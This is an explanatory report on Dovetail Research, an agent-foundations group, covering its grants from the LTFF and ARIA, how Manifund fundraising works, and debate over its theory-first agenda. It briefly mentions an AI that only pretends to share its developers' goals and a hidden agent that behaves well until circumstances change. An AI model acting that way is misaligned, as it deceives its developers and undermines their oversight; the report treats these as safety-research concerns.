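# Dovetail Research and its fundraising on Manifund

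## What is Dovetail, and how does a project raise money on Manifund?

Dovetail is a small research group that works on agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals, optimization and world models are. Its aim is to make advanced AI safer. Alex Altair, an independent researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area, leads the group, and Alfred Harwood, a physicist by training, has led its later fellowships with him. The group depends on grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid for its first fellowship, and the UK government's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded it since 2025. Manifund is a charitable funding website where anyone can post a public proposal and donors choose which ones to support. Manifund says it bets on "unproven people, speculative projects", and Dovetail's attempt to prove theorems about future AI systems fits that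 description fairly well.

### What agent foundations asks

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair suspected that every system that reliably reaches its goals in many different surroundings must contain a model of those surroundings, and asked how anyone could prove it. For example, a walker who can find the valley floor in fog, from any starting point on any hill, presumably has a model of the hill. A ball rolling down a hill also stops at the bottom every time, but it contains no such model.

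*General Agents need World Models*, by Richens and colleagues, gives a partial answer. Dovetail (2025) summarised its theorem in a call for new fellows: a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that achieves every goal in a certain set must hold enough information to reconstruct the whole environment. Researchers call that information a world model. One project offered to applicants was to find a more plausible set of goals from which the same conclusion follows. The hope is that results like this will help people examine a trained AI system and tell whether it is an agent, or contains one, before it does any harm.

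Altair draws a comparison with Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and with the Church-Turing thesis, which let them answer questions about the limits of computing. Nobody has an equivalent for agents. On its wiki page *Pre-paradigmatic*, Dovetail uses the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's vocabulary to say that researchers broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need explaining, but not on concepts, theories or methods. Much of the work is therefore looking for definitions. Altair wants to use proofs to understand how systems behave, and does not expect to prove any particular AI safe.

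In August 2025 he argued in *Agent foundations* that experiments have almost no part in this work. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, building one as a test would be reckless, and he thinks current AI models do not show the relevant phenomenon. He compared the work to computability theory and doubted that Alan Turing needed any experiments for his 1936 paper.

A long reply under the essay criticised this argument in detail. The commenter wrote that most pure mathematics never finds a practical use, and that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalises neatly. Humans and today's AI models are both somewhat agent-like and available for study, so the commenter questioned why anyone should trust a theory about superhuman agents that doesn't help us understand either. Another reader answered with a list of ideas that began in thought, from Galileo's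 relativity to Landauer's lower limit on the energy used in computing. The critic replied that those ideas succeeded only because scientists then checked them against experiments.

The critic seems right about that last point, but Altair's practice is less detached than his essay makes it sound. He keeps a list of cases that a good definition has to make sense of, including a ball on a slope, an ideal gas at equilibrium, biological evolution and human beings. This is a loose check on the theory, and it gives a funder little to judge the work by, since there is no benchmark score, no trained model, and quite possibly no theorem for several years.

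### From a camp project to a named group

According to Dovetail's *Contributors* page, Altair is a "two-time college dropout" who was a fellow at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the field began), a scholar at MATS (a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors) and a research lead at AI Safety Camp (where volunteers join small teams for a few months). He has worked at several companies but never in academia. He began independent research at the start of 2022 and compared its stage and scope to roughly the beginning of a PhD. He thought one more person would do more good by slowing AI development than by joining agent foundations, but he continued because he was best at theory.

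In the same agenda, he guessed that by the end of his third year he ought to have something he could write up as a paper. Early in 2025 he published *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, where he wrote, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result." He found it encouraging that people kept funding him, inviting him to workshops and choosing to work with him. But he discounted these signs because he had repeatedly seen others get them while, in his opinion, using the money poorly.

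Dovetail grew out of an AI Safety Camp project that Altair led partly to find out whether he should be leading other people at all. Participants spent most of its three months learning the background. In September 2024, after receiving the LTFF grant, he advertised a fellowship as a second attempt. This time he paid people, chose applicants who already cared about agent foundations, and left room to extend their terms. The four fellows still spent most of three months learning the background. He concluded that three months was too short for this kind of research, extended the fellowship, and aimed to raise enough to hire people full-time for at least a year.

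During that fellowship, Altair gave the group its name, a website and a wiki. He wanted the research agenda to define Dovetail, "rather than … a specific set of people", because he had opinions about far more problems than he could ever work on himself. He wanted a say in which problems received resources, but did not think he should be the visible focus. The wiki was also meant to help with fundraising. Altair had struggled to write one standard account of the agenda because applicants and grantmakers each need detail on different parts of it, and linked pages let them choose which parts to read.

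In early 2025, Dovetail's shared background was still mostly an intention. Altair explained in *About this wiki* that he was writing all of it himself and using "we" to convey ideas he hoped the group would come to share. He let the four fellows follow their interests, so each took up a different project, and he could not keep up with the technical side of all four. A donor at that point would have been backing Altair's judgment rather than the group's.

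That changed somewhat when Altair began to share the leadership with Harwood, who was apparently one of those four fellows. Harwood studied natural sciences, wrote a physics PhD at University College London on feedback loops in quantum mechanics, and became interested in agent foundations at AI Safety Camp in January 2024. By the 2025 call for fellows, he and Altair were leading Dovetail together, Harwood from the UK and Altair from California. In that call, Dovetail described itself as an international team that works remotely, has no office, and meets two to five times a week. After the ARIA grant, it looked especially for people in the UK, and the notice for *Research Fellowship (2026)* restricted applications to them.

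### How a Manifund listing works

Anyone can create a public project listing on Manifund for work that benefits the public and that a US charity may legally fund. The applicant describes the project, states how much money it needs and sets a deadline.

Williams's *Operationalizing Agentic Integrity*, a small example, proposed a set of tests for whether AI agents deceive their supervisors. The listing had a minimum of $6,000, a funding goal of $10,000 and a closing date of 6 February 2026. Below the summary, the applicant answers set questions: what the goals are and how the applicant will reach them, what the money will pay for, who is on the team and what they have done before, how the project might fail, and how much the applicant has raised in the past twelve months and from whom. The last answer is especially useful for following a group's finances because it includes money raised outside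 Manifund.

Donors then make offers. An offer is a pledge, and if the project misses its minimum by the closing date, Manifund returns the money.

A project's minimum can be far below its goal. Krueger's *Evitable* sought $1.5 million for a new non-profit on the risks of AI but set the minimum at $1,000. With a month left, the listing had raised $5,182, about five times the minimum but only about 0.35% of the goal. A listing can therefore succeed under the site's rules without raising nearly enough to carry out its plan. A low minimum lets the applicant keep whatever comes in, while a higher one protects donors from funding a part of the project too small to be useful. For a research fellowship, a sensible minimum is probably the cost of one person for one term.

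After a project reaches its minimum, the applicant must still sign a grant agreement and Manifund must approve the grant before the money is released. Manifund, whose legal name is Manifold for Charity, sets out the terms in its *Process for selecting grantees*. Recipients may spend the money only on charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes. They may not intervene in election campaigns and, in almost all cases, may not lobby for legislation. Staff then review whether the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission. They check legitimacy more than scientific merit, which Manifund mostly leaves to the people offering money to judge. After approval, the money goes into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it from there, according to Manifund's description when it launched its regranting programme in 2023.

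### Donors and regrantors

Donors and regrantors can both fund a listing, and their offers can look much alike on the page. A donor gives their own money, while a regrantor spends a budget that Manifund has assigned them from other donors' money, decides alone where it should go, and publishes the reasons. A regrantor can also approach a researcher who has not applied and write the proposal for them, while a donor can only choose from proposals that applicants have already posted. Formally, both recommend a grant and Manifold for Charity makes it.

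The distinction has recently become less clear. In *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026), Manifund asked employees of AI laboratories, many of them newly wealthy, to fund part of their own regranting budgets.

The programme is small by the standards of AI safety funding. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a data page with entries up to June 2026, lists a total of $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, by 22 regrantors. An undated counter on Manifund's front page shows $5.64 million given through regrantors and $18 million to projects altogether. The data page also lists 146 individual grants made between April 2025 and June 2026, and no entry names Dovetail or Altair. The largest of these grants was $200,000, from the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda to Forethought, a group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, but about three quarters were for $10,000 or less.

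Altair paid his first fellows $25 an hour, so a typical $10,000 regrant would pay one person for 400 hours, or ten full-time weeks. He estimates that a new researcher needs about three months to get up to speed, so the money would run out before the actual research started. A theory group like Dovetail would therefore need either several regrantors at once or one willing to give much more than usual.

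### Why a small theory group might use the site

Regrantors do sometimes give more than that for theory. The same index lists $80,000 from three regrantors for research on acausal interactions (roughly, coordination between agents that cannot affect one another) and $40,000 from one regrantor, Thomas Larsen, for a project called "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models". Larsen also gave half of the $80,000, and his published reasons are largely about the people involved. He thought the team was unusually clear-headed and had asked several people he trusts about them. Judgments like these may be about the best evidence a funder can get in a field without experiments.

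It also suits the way the programme works. Manifund (2025) argued that a regrantor who decides alone will back speculative work that a committee would end up rejecting, and that money can reach a recipient's bank account in under a week. Individuals as well as organisations can receive grants, which helps a group that has little institutional structure yet. A project also needs to convince only one person. *Why I funded PIBBSS* reproduces a comment by a funder who gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme that supports AI safety researchers. Although the funder acknowledged that some of the basic research PIBBSS supports has a low chance of succeeding, they gave because it might prove critical if the alignment problem turns out harder than expected. Agent foundations needs somebody to make a similar argument for it.

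The same features can work against an applicant. Manifund encourages regrantors to look for "local" grants, opportunities in their own networks that larger funders have not noticed. A theorist whom no regrantor knows has to rely on whoever happens to read the open listing.

Comments on a listing stay public, so later funders can read them. Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation that received its first $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Manifund thinks that early public comments by two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a larger grantmaker. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which then won a $160 million grant. In a smaller case that may be closer to Dovetail's, $7,200 paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. A year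 later, Long founded an organisation that has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund chose both success stories for an appeal to donors, and good researchers might well have found money elsewhere, so the stories are weak evidence that the comments caused the later success. More plausibly, a specific, signed judgment from a known researcher saves the next funder some work, especially when there are no results to inspect.

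Doubts also remain visible on the page. When Manifund announced that it would publish the names, amounts and reasons for every regrant, a commenter pointed out that an online search would reveal far more about applicants with rare names than about those with common ones. Manifund recommended applying to other funders for sensitive grants, including the LTFF.

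## How much has Dovetail raised, and from whom?

Searching Manifund for "Dovetail", "Altair", "Harwood" or "agent foundations" turns up no listing by the group. A fellow may still have posted a project under their own name, or the group may have posted one since June 2026. The group doesn't appear in the index of regrants on Manifund either, but that index omits all gifts from ordinary donors and 185 regrants made outside the fifteen months it covers. Some of the earlier regrants were large. In January 2024, according to *Regranting in 2026*, Dan Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a PhD student and an undergraduate who were building a test of hazardous knowledge.

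Altair's account makes an early Manifund grant unlikely. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he explained where the first fellowship's money had gone and mentioned the LTFF grant and some money of his own. He directed readers who wanted to fund more research to Patreon, a site for small regular donations. If he had had an open Manifund listing, he would presumably have linked to that instead.

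The money that anyone can trace therefore came from elsewhere, and only the LTFF grant has an exact figure.

| Source | When | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | 2024 | $60,000 | The first fellowship, or Altair's own salary if he preferred |
| Altair himself | Before the LTFF money arrived | Unknown | Pay for one future fellow |
| Patreon donors | From early 2025 | Unknown | More hours of research |
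| ARIA | 2025 | At most £500,000 | More team members for a year |

### What the LTFF's $60,000 paid for

By mid-February 2025, about $24,000 of the grant had been paid to the four fellows. At $25 an hour, that is about 240 hours each, or around eighteen hours a week over three months, so the first fellowship was in practice a half-time job. Altair had let the fellows choose their hours, and they worked fewer than he had budgeted for. He put the savings towards the extension.

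Money doesn't seem to have limited the size of that first group. Fourteen people applied, Altair interviewed four and accepted three, and the remaining place went automatically to someone from his AI Safety Camp project. He turned people down because they weren't really interested in agent foundations, had research interests too far from his, knew too little mathematics, or knew so much that he couldn't have helped them. Even so, the applicants impressed him enough that he wished he had more funding to give out.

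He probably lacked money for longer commitments. He hoped to offer people a full-time year, which costs about $52,000 per person at $25 an hour. The LTFF grant would have paid for one person, with $8,000 left over.

Altair also paid contractors for other services. He tried to hire some to write up two existing theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. The theorems, the internal model principle and the good regulator theorem, both concern when a controller must contain a model of the thing it controls. Plenty of people were interested, but he soon decided the work would cost far more than it was worth. He still wanted it done, and invited people to persuade him that they could do it at a reasonable price.

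The contractors probably received a fairly small part of the grant. Altair expected another three months of the fellowship to bring total spending to about $60,000. If the fellows kept working at the same pace, their pay would reach $48,000 by then, leaving about $12,000 for contractors and for the fellow he had at first paid himself. This estimate is rough because elsewhere in the same post he said the extension would last four months, and a fourth month of pay would use $8,000 of the $12,000.

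### Did Altair pay himself?

Altair wrote that he didn't know whether to report a salary, so he listed the facts. The LTFF told him in its offer email that he could spend the whole grant on his own salary. The money went into his personal bank account, and he reported it as income to the US tax authority. After he applied but before the money came, he paid one future fellow with his own money. He came to think of this payment as part of the grant, but he didn't include it in the $24,000.

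The LTFF funded an individual, who chose to spend the money on other people through the fellowship. He planned to reconsider whether to keep paying researchers himself once the total reached $60,000, based on factors including new funding and "how the AI and geopolitical situation is going".

If spending did reach $60,000, Altair kept none of the grant, though he led the group for more than half a year. This makes the first fellowship look cheaper than it was, because the $25 an hour covered only the fellows' time. Altair recruited them, met them every week, wrote the wiki and built the website for free. A funder who wanted the same arrangement to last several years would probably have to pay for his time too.

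The Patreon page probably made little difference to Dovetail's funding. Altair asked people paid by AI safety funders not to donate, because taxes and fees would take another share of the money before it returned to the field. This ruled out many of the people most likely to care about agent foundations. He suggested that anyone who just wanted the warm feeling of giving could buy him a textbook instead.

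### The ARIA grant

The next grant was probably larger and came from ARIA, a government agency. ARIA's programme directors each choose a broad area of research and can award "opportunity seeds", grants for promising work outside the agency's main programmes. One director, David Dalrymple (better known as davidad), issued the *Mathematics for Safe AI funding call* for work on how mathematics, "from scientific world-models to mathematical proofs", could ensure that powerful AI systems behave safely and as intended. He initially planned to fund around ten proposals with up to £500,000 each, though ARIA expected most grants to be smaller.

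In the end there were fifteen, and ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail among the active ones. Several others on the list are about checking software or hardware. Ciaran McCreesh, for instance, works on verifying programs that solve constraint problems, while Edoardo Manino and Mirco Giacobbe study AI safety at the hardware level. These entries have project titles, but Dovetail's is just called "Dovetail Research", so ARIA may have backed the group's whole agenda rather than one problem. The entry also names Harwood and not Altair, which fits the preference for fellows in the UK.

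It is unclear how much of the £500,000 Dovetail received, but its 2025 job advertisement allows a rough estimate of what the fellows would cost. Dovetail offered a full-time rate of £36,000 a year to roughly four to six people, besides the two leaders. Everyone would start with ten weeks, and some would stay for a year. Four people working full-time for ten weeks would cost about £28,000, while six working full-time for a year would cost £216,000. The real figure is probably between these, since Dovetail promised only some extensions and let people work half-time. Even the higher figure is less than half of the maximum grant, though it excludes any pay for Harwood and Altair.

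The length of the grant is also a little uncertain. In the call, which closed on 15 September 2025, Dovetail said the money would pay for more team members "over the next year". In April 2026, a notice from the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised another ten-week fellowship and said that Dovetail had "recently received funding from ARIA". This might refer to a second grant, but it is more likely the first, described in much the same words as before. *Research Fellowship (2026)* gives 1 June as the latest start date, so ten weeks would end by about 10 August, just inside the original year. Unlike the 2025 call, the same notice does not mention staying on for a full year, but it is a short summary and may have left this out.

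### Was the second fellowship more expensive?

A salary of £36,000 a year comes to about £18.50 an hour for someone working 37.5 hours a week. At roughly $1.35 to the pound, the exchange rate in September 2025, that is almost exactly the $25 an hour that Altair paid the first fellows. The cost to Dovetail may be somewhat higher if the fellows are legally employees, because they would then get paid holidays and Dovetail would owe employer's taxes.

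Dovetail did change how it chose people. It paid applicants who passed two interviews £200 to write a detailed research proposal. It expected this to take six to ten hours, so the rate was between £20 and £33 an hour, higher than the fellowship's own rate. A full-time fellow costs about £6,900 over ten weeks, so avoiding one poor choice would save enough to pay for more than thirty proposals.

Dovetail estimated that a newcomer needs about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the ideas relate to the research problems. A full-time fellow would be paid about £4,200 over that time, before being able to do much research. That cost is easier to justify if the fellow stays for a year, and Dovetail described the ten-week fellowship as an extended trial for working together longer-term.

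The first fellows needed three months of training, but they worked about half-time, so their 240 hours match the estimate of six full-time weeks. A $10,000 regrant pays for ten full-time weeks, which by this estimate would leave a new fellow about four for research. That is slightly better than the three-month figure implied, but still not enough time to expect a theorem.

### Where could the next grant come from?

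Dovetail cannot return to its first funder, the LTFF, whose outgoing team announced in 2026 that the fund was closing. On the same day, EA Funds, the organisation that ran the LTFF, launched a replacement called the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund started with a seed grant of about $1 million, enough for sixteen grants the size of Dovetail's first one, and EA Funds hoped to raise much more. EA Funds expected a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thought the field had too few organisations able to use it.

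The new fund accepts applications at any time and aims to publish quarterly reports on what it supports and why. Individuals can apply, as Altair did to the LTFF, and so can new organisations. The fund expects existing organisations to propose a new idea. Dovetail has used its name since early 2025 and has advertised three rounds of fellowships, so a request to continue the same agenda might not fit well.

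Manifund is another possible source of funding, and its regrantors have supported at least one project close to Dovetail's interests. In November 2025, the regrantor Thomas Larsen gave the researcher Thane Ruthenis $40,000 for *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*. That is two thirds of what the LTFF gave Dovetail, and would pay one person $25 an hour for forty full-time weeks. No other regrantor contributed during the period Manifund's index covers, but the project was still the thirteenth-largest by regranted money.

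Larsen's reasons would be useful to anyone planning a similar application, but the index includes regrantors' comments only for the eight largest projects. If he judged Ruthenis's project mainly by the people involved, as he did with the acausal research team, he might not support world-model research by people he knows less well.

These two projects received $120,000, about 6% of the $2.0 million that regrantors gave away over the fifteen months. Larsen supplied $80,000 of it. The index lists only five grants by him, worth $100,000 altogether, so four fifths of his giving went to these two theory projects. Lauren Mangla and Ryan Kidd provided the other $40,000, all of it for the acausal research. Two projects are limited evidence, but they suggest that a theory group hoping for a large regrant would have had very few people to persuade, and that Larsen was the obvious one to approach.

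By the end of June 2026, regrantors had spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget, so a Dovetail listing posted that summer would have depended on ordinary donors or on Manifund finding money for another round.

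## What research did Dovetail ask funders to support?

Dovetail describes its plans most fully in its research wiki, which is odd as a funding proposal. Manifund applicants have to name a sum, explain what it will pay for and describe how the project might fail, but Dovetail's *Our research agenda* has no budget, timetable or discussion of failure. Altair wrote that the wiki was meant only to help people who already know the field see where Dovetail fits, not to persuade anyone. Dovetail also warns that its research problems, which are largely searches for definitions, have no well-defined success criteria. A donor could learn from the wiki what Dovetail hopes to understand, but not how to judge after a year whether the money had helped.

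### Dovetail's research bets

Dovetail's stated mission is to "help humanity safely navigate the creation of powerful AI systems". It describes its strategy as a set of bets.

Dovetail's first bet is that mathematicians can turn many of the arguments that advanced AI threatens human survival into theorems. It believes the threat is real and urgent, but says everyone who shares this belief relies on conceptual arguments. These arguments give little guidance on how to proceed safely, other than not to proceed at all, and many machine learning engineers don't accept them. Altair had already opened a 2024 talk, *What structure is and why it matters*, with the same observation.

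A typical argument is that training is likely to produce a dangerous AI system, such as one that only pretends to share its developers' goals, because there are more ways for a system to be dangerous than safe. Researchers call this a counting argument, but nobody has done the counting yet. Dovetail thinks a formal version would help AI developers coordinate and make regulation more legitimate. People would probably then disagree about the theorem's assumptions, but that would still be progress, because a sceptic could point to the exact assumption they reject.

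Dovetail says it is not currently trying to verify AI systems or software, which sets it apart from several other projects that ARIA funds.

Dovetail's other main bet is that it can help find safe AI architectures. It thinks a system's safety depends largely on a few general properties, such as how strongly it optimizes, whether it optimizes only within a limited domain, and how closely its design resembles that of an ideal agent. Dovetail expects mathematics to be a more efficient way to find these properties than experiments on existing models, and expects people to be able to apply the conclusions to the systems they build. The bet succeeds only if all of these assumptions are true.

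### How could a theorem make AI safer?

Dovetail's *How theory can help AI safety* concedes that it is very hard to see how a paper on category theory would change what programmers at OpenAI type. The most direct way for theory to help would be through calculation, as when Newton used his theory to work out tides and the paths of projectiles. Dovetail doesn't expect agent foundations to be useful in this way.

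A theory can also show that something is possible. Einstein's equation E = mc² suggested that matter holds an enormous amount of energy, which gave physicists a reason to study radioactivity before they understood the atomic nucleus. Dovetail hopes for a mathematical description of a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or switch it off, which would give engineers a specification to build to.

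Other theories show that something is impractical. Chaos theory, combined with observations of the weather, lets meteorologists calculate how quickly their errors grow, which gives them good reason not to forecast a particular day a month ahead. Dovetail wants a similar result about how good or bad the future would probably be if an AI maximized a slightly wrong version of human values. Many researchers' fears depend on the answer, but no theorem yet supports any particular answer.

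Dovetail mostly expects qualitative results. Programmers know to avoid an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of its input size without working out the exact number of steps. A theorem might likewise show that some outcome becomes exponentially less likely as a system grows. Dovetail's own example is a result showing that a training method has a greater than zero chance of producing a corrigible system. Further work would need to show how large that chance is, since it could be as small as one in a trillion, and then turn the result into advice on writing training code.

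### The agent structure problem

Much of the agenda concerns whether a system that behaves like an agent must also work like one inside. The researcher Scott Garrabrant asked this in 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where much of this research appears. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth asked more specifically whether a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Altair's AI Safety Camp team, which included Harwood, spent a few hours a week on the question in early 2024.

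Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* defines a system's behavior as the actions it takes in response to what it observes, and its structure as how it produces those actions. For example, bubblesort and quicksort return the same sorted list by different steps. Dovetail cares about structure because people can observe a system in only some situations, and its structure determines what it will do in the others.

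*Agent* lists the five parts of the structure Dovetail has in mind: a boundary with the environment, channels for input and output, a world model, a representation of values, and a way to choose actions using the values and the model. Dovetail's intuitive argument for the world model is that the same actions can help in one environment and do harm in another, so a system that succeeds in every environment must use its observations to work out which one it is in.

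### Altair's formal version

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tried to make this precise. A policy and an environment take turns. At each step the environment sends the policy an observation, the policy updates its memory and chooses an action, and the action changes the state of the environment. The policy sees only the observation and never the environment's full state. Altair then needs four more ingredients:

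- **The environment class** contains all the worlds a policy might face, and it has to be varied. If every world were a maze without loops, "stay against the left wall" would always work, and nobody would call that rule an agent.
- **The policy class** contains all the systems under comparison, from ideal agents to systems with no agent structure at all. Each needs a definite internal design, since otherwise there would be no structure to measure.
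- **Performance** is a number for how well a policy has done by a certain time across all the environments. Altair leaves the formula open but thinks expected utility is the most natural choice. This gives each state of the world a score and averages over environments, perhaps with more weight on simple ones.
- **The degree of agent structure** is 1 for an ideal agent and about 0 for most policies.

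Altair runs every policy in every environment up to time *t*. He keeps only those that come within some margin ε of ideal performance and have a description no longer than some length ℓ. He hopes to find a function *f* such that every remaining policy π has a degree of agent structure *S* of at least

*S*(π) ≥ *f*(*t*, ε, ℓ).

Ideally, *f* would approach 1 as the policies run longer, the margin shrinks towards zero and the length limit tightens. Someone could then tell Altair how many parameters a model has, how long it ran and how well it did, and he could tell them the least agent structure it could contain.

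The inequality is trivially true if *f* is always zero, so the interesting question is whether *f* rises and, if so, how quickly. The answer might depend on which of the three quantities approaches its limit first. Altair says this isn't yet a conjecture, because he has said what kind of object each ingredient is but hasn't defined most of them. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* uses the phrase "pre-formal conjecture".

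### The giant lookup table

The length limit is needed because good behavior alone can't imply agent structure. A lookup table, which lists an action for every possible sequence of observations, can behave well without that structure. If a robot in a maze gets one yes-or-no observation per step, a table for ten steps has 2,046 rows. Someone could fill it in by asking an excellent agent what it would do in each case. The table would then perform exactly as well as the agent, with no world model, values or planning.

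But the table grows exponentially, and for a hundred steps it would need more than 10³⁰ rows. A much shorter policy that behaves the same way has to exploit some pattern in the table, and Altair suggests that this compression produces the structure. Because a ten-line program can't do much, he sets the limit on the policy's length high enough to allow at least one real agent. As an alternative to the limit, he considers adding new environments, since a finite table has no rows for situations its author left out.

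The varied environments rule out short tricks like following a wall, and the length limit rules out enormous tables, but nobody has shown that only agents are left. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint described a procedure that starts with a rough plan and repeatedly samples several possible world models. It adjusts the plan a little for each one, giving more weight to models that score better. Flint argued that it should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like, although it never stores an overall picture of the world. The procedure is slow to run but short to write down, so a limit on description length wouldn't rule it out. Altair hasn't given a definition of "agent" that would settle whether the procedure counts as one.

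Flint also suggested a virus that makes a whole population cough, and a program that takes over many computers through one software flaw. Another commenter, Adam Jermyn, replied that neither steers the world robustly, because immune systems adapt and somebody eventually fixes the flaw. Wentworth agreed that robustness belonged in the problem and had forgotten to include it. He added that a counterexample might only reveal a gap in the problem's wording, and that a disproof should show that nothing basically like the claim is true. This standard is reasonable while the definitions are still changing, but it makes the idea very hard to refute.

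### What would a selection theorem settle?

A selection theorem shows that systems selected for good performance must have a certain property or structure. Training a neural network is a kind of selection, since it moves the network away from settings that perform badly. If Altair's inequality holds for a useful *f*, a developer could learn something about the inside of a trained model from its performance alone. Altair wants to work from the top down, unlike researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who start by examining a network's parts.

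He also expects a good theorem to show which definition of an agent is right. Claude Shannon derived his measure of information from four intuitive axioms, which people found a convincing reason to adopt it. One weaker result to try first is that any policy that performs better than average has at least a little agent structure. Another is that successful policies contain a model of their environment, which is close to what Richens and colleagues proved.

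Altair would find a disproof equally exciting. Dovetail argues that if systems can perform well in many environments without being agents, they would be less dangerous, and developers could use them instead of agents. This argument seems hasty, because a system that reliably steers every environment towards a bad outcome does harm whether or not it has a separate world model and planner.

A positive answer would also be limited, because it would give only a minimum. A developer could learn from it that a model must be at least partly an agent, but never that a model isn't one. When a commenter asked about agents hidden inside a larger system, Altair replied that the method would miss a hidden agent that didn't affect performance during the measured period, though it would detect one "in the limit". A comment on a related post, *When does external behaviour imply interal structure*, compares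 this to a box with a button that closes a circuit. The box could contain a plain switch or a radio link to a computer elsewhere, and pressing the button won't reveal which. The hidden agent is arguably the most worrying case for safety, since it would behave well until circumstances changed.

### The projects on offer in 2025

Dovetail gave its 2025 applicants smaller problems than this. In addition to adapting the theorem by Richens and colleagues, Dovetail suggested five projects:

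- Extend a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd from one time step to several, or from changes in entropy to changes in utility.
- Solve an open problem about "natural latents" that Wentworth and David Lorell had posed.
- Write an explainer for Brudno's theorem, a 1983 result on entropy and the complexity of a dynamical system's trajectories.
- Make progress on formalizing the fragility of value, the idea that a future optimized for slightly wrong values could lose almost everything people care about.
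- Review the literature on when utility functions and the rewards of reinforcement learning are compatible, and which results apply to both.

The explainer and the literature review don't require a new theorem, which is sensible for a ten-week term. Dovetail expected results to take longer than that and asked only for a write-up of some kind. A reader who had written a paper on a related question with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter replied that the two formalisms in the last project are about the same in one common setting, provided the utility function is continuous.

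### Is this a sound way to do research?

Altair has had to explain why none of these projects involves an experiment. In *Agent foundations*, he argued that his work differs from both ordinary mathematics and ordinary science. Mathematicians don't need their theorems to describe anything real, but he wants to understand something real. Scientists start with something they have observed and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, so he can study it without examining any particular agent.

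He also thinks AI researchers already know the relevant laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms they wrote, but don't understand what those laws will produce. He compares this to an unproved conjecture, where the axioms already determine whether it is true but nobody has worked out the answer. Chemists, by contrast, had to run experiments to find the right laws, because many different laws would fit everyday experience.

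Altair's historical examples show that theory can come before technology. People invented Turing-complete programming languages before they built Turing-complete computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers existed. His claim that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers was weaker. Readers pointed out that Turing had been trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair replied that he wasn't very confident about the history.

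The critic who wrote the long reply, an outsider to AI safety whose name no longer appears on *Agent foundations*, thought such examples misleading because people remember only the elegant theories that worked. The critic quoted the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who accepted that astronomers were right to look for a simple rule behind the planets' motion but thought sociologists who studied happiness the same way might spend a long time on elegant equations with unjustified simplifications. It isn't clear whether agents are more like planets or happiness. Mateusz Bagiński, a member of Altair's 2024 team, wrote that agents might be like complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat things but have to observe or simulate the rest.

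The reader aysja, who had listed ideas that began in thought, added that most experiments also lead nowhere and that a few great successes can justify a lot of failed theory. The critic replied that a failed experiment at least shows a researcher that an idea is wrong. A theorist with the wrong definition can keep proving correct theorems about it for years. This is probably the most serious objection to funding the work, because a donor would see steady output whether or not the definition was right.

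The critic also thought Altair was missing important data on how closely people and current AI models resemble agents. The reply quotes a prediction by Nate Soares of MIRI that the first minds humanity makes will be a mess, with no clearly separate goal. If so, a theory of tidy agents might fail just when people need it most. Dovetail partly answers this by allowing for fuzzy boundaries and for world models mixed up with planning, and it wants to measure agent structure by degree. But measuring by degree weakens Altair's claim that existing models don't show the phenomenon he wants to study. If every policy has some degree of agent structure, then today's chatbots have some too, and researchers could try to measure it.

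Altair replied that the critic had exaggerated his position. He said he had used "experiments" to mean things like training a neural network, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He promised to work out concrete applications once he had a theory with strong claims. He said he didn't have one yet and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years.

The commenter Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter experiments can't reach. Altair answered that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and Showell asked to see some. Altair had none, but another researcher, Cole Wyeth, offered one. He had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at a theoretically important sequence-prediction task without extra training. They apparently are, though Wyeth called the link to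 theory very loose.

The same argument came up in 2026 in comments on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*. One commenter, who had given a talk on the field, said its theories are supposed to apply to any agent and asked why so few people had tried them on modern language models, for example by investigating how Gemini updates its beliefs. A defender of the field answered, as Altair had, that the dangerous systems don't exist yet, and added that a future AI might invent a completely different kind of AI.

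*Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a sympathetic response to Altair from November 2025, takes the sensible middle position that evidence about one kind of system can help people predict another, but only if they first have an argument that the two are alike in the relevant way. On this view, theory makes experiments more useful, and theorists have good reason to want experiments.

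The critic believed Altair when he said that the whole purpose of his research was to reduce the risk from AI. The critic also denied having meant that Altair shouldn't get money or status, saying "quite the opposite".

### What would the agenda have to deliver?

To affect how companies build AI, Dovetail would first need to define agent structure in a way that someone could measure in a neural network. Altair's scale depends on what an ideal agent is, but Dovetail's *Ideal agent* says there won't be just one version, and that the group doesn't yet know which versions will be useful.

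It would then need a theorem that gives useful answers for a model of fixed size after a fixed amount of training, because a limit describes only what happens eventually. The critic noted that an algorithm can be efficient in theory and still have constants too large for anyone to use it, and Altair's inequality could have the same problem. If it guaranteed only that a large language model scores at least 0.0001 for agent structure, no developer would change anything. Dovetail is right that programmers often manage without exact numbers, but programmers also have long experience of which algorithms run fast enough in practice, and nobody has such experience with theorems about agents.

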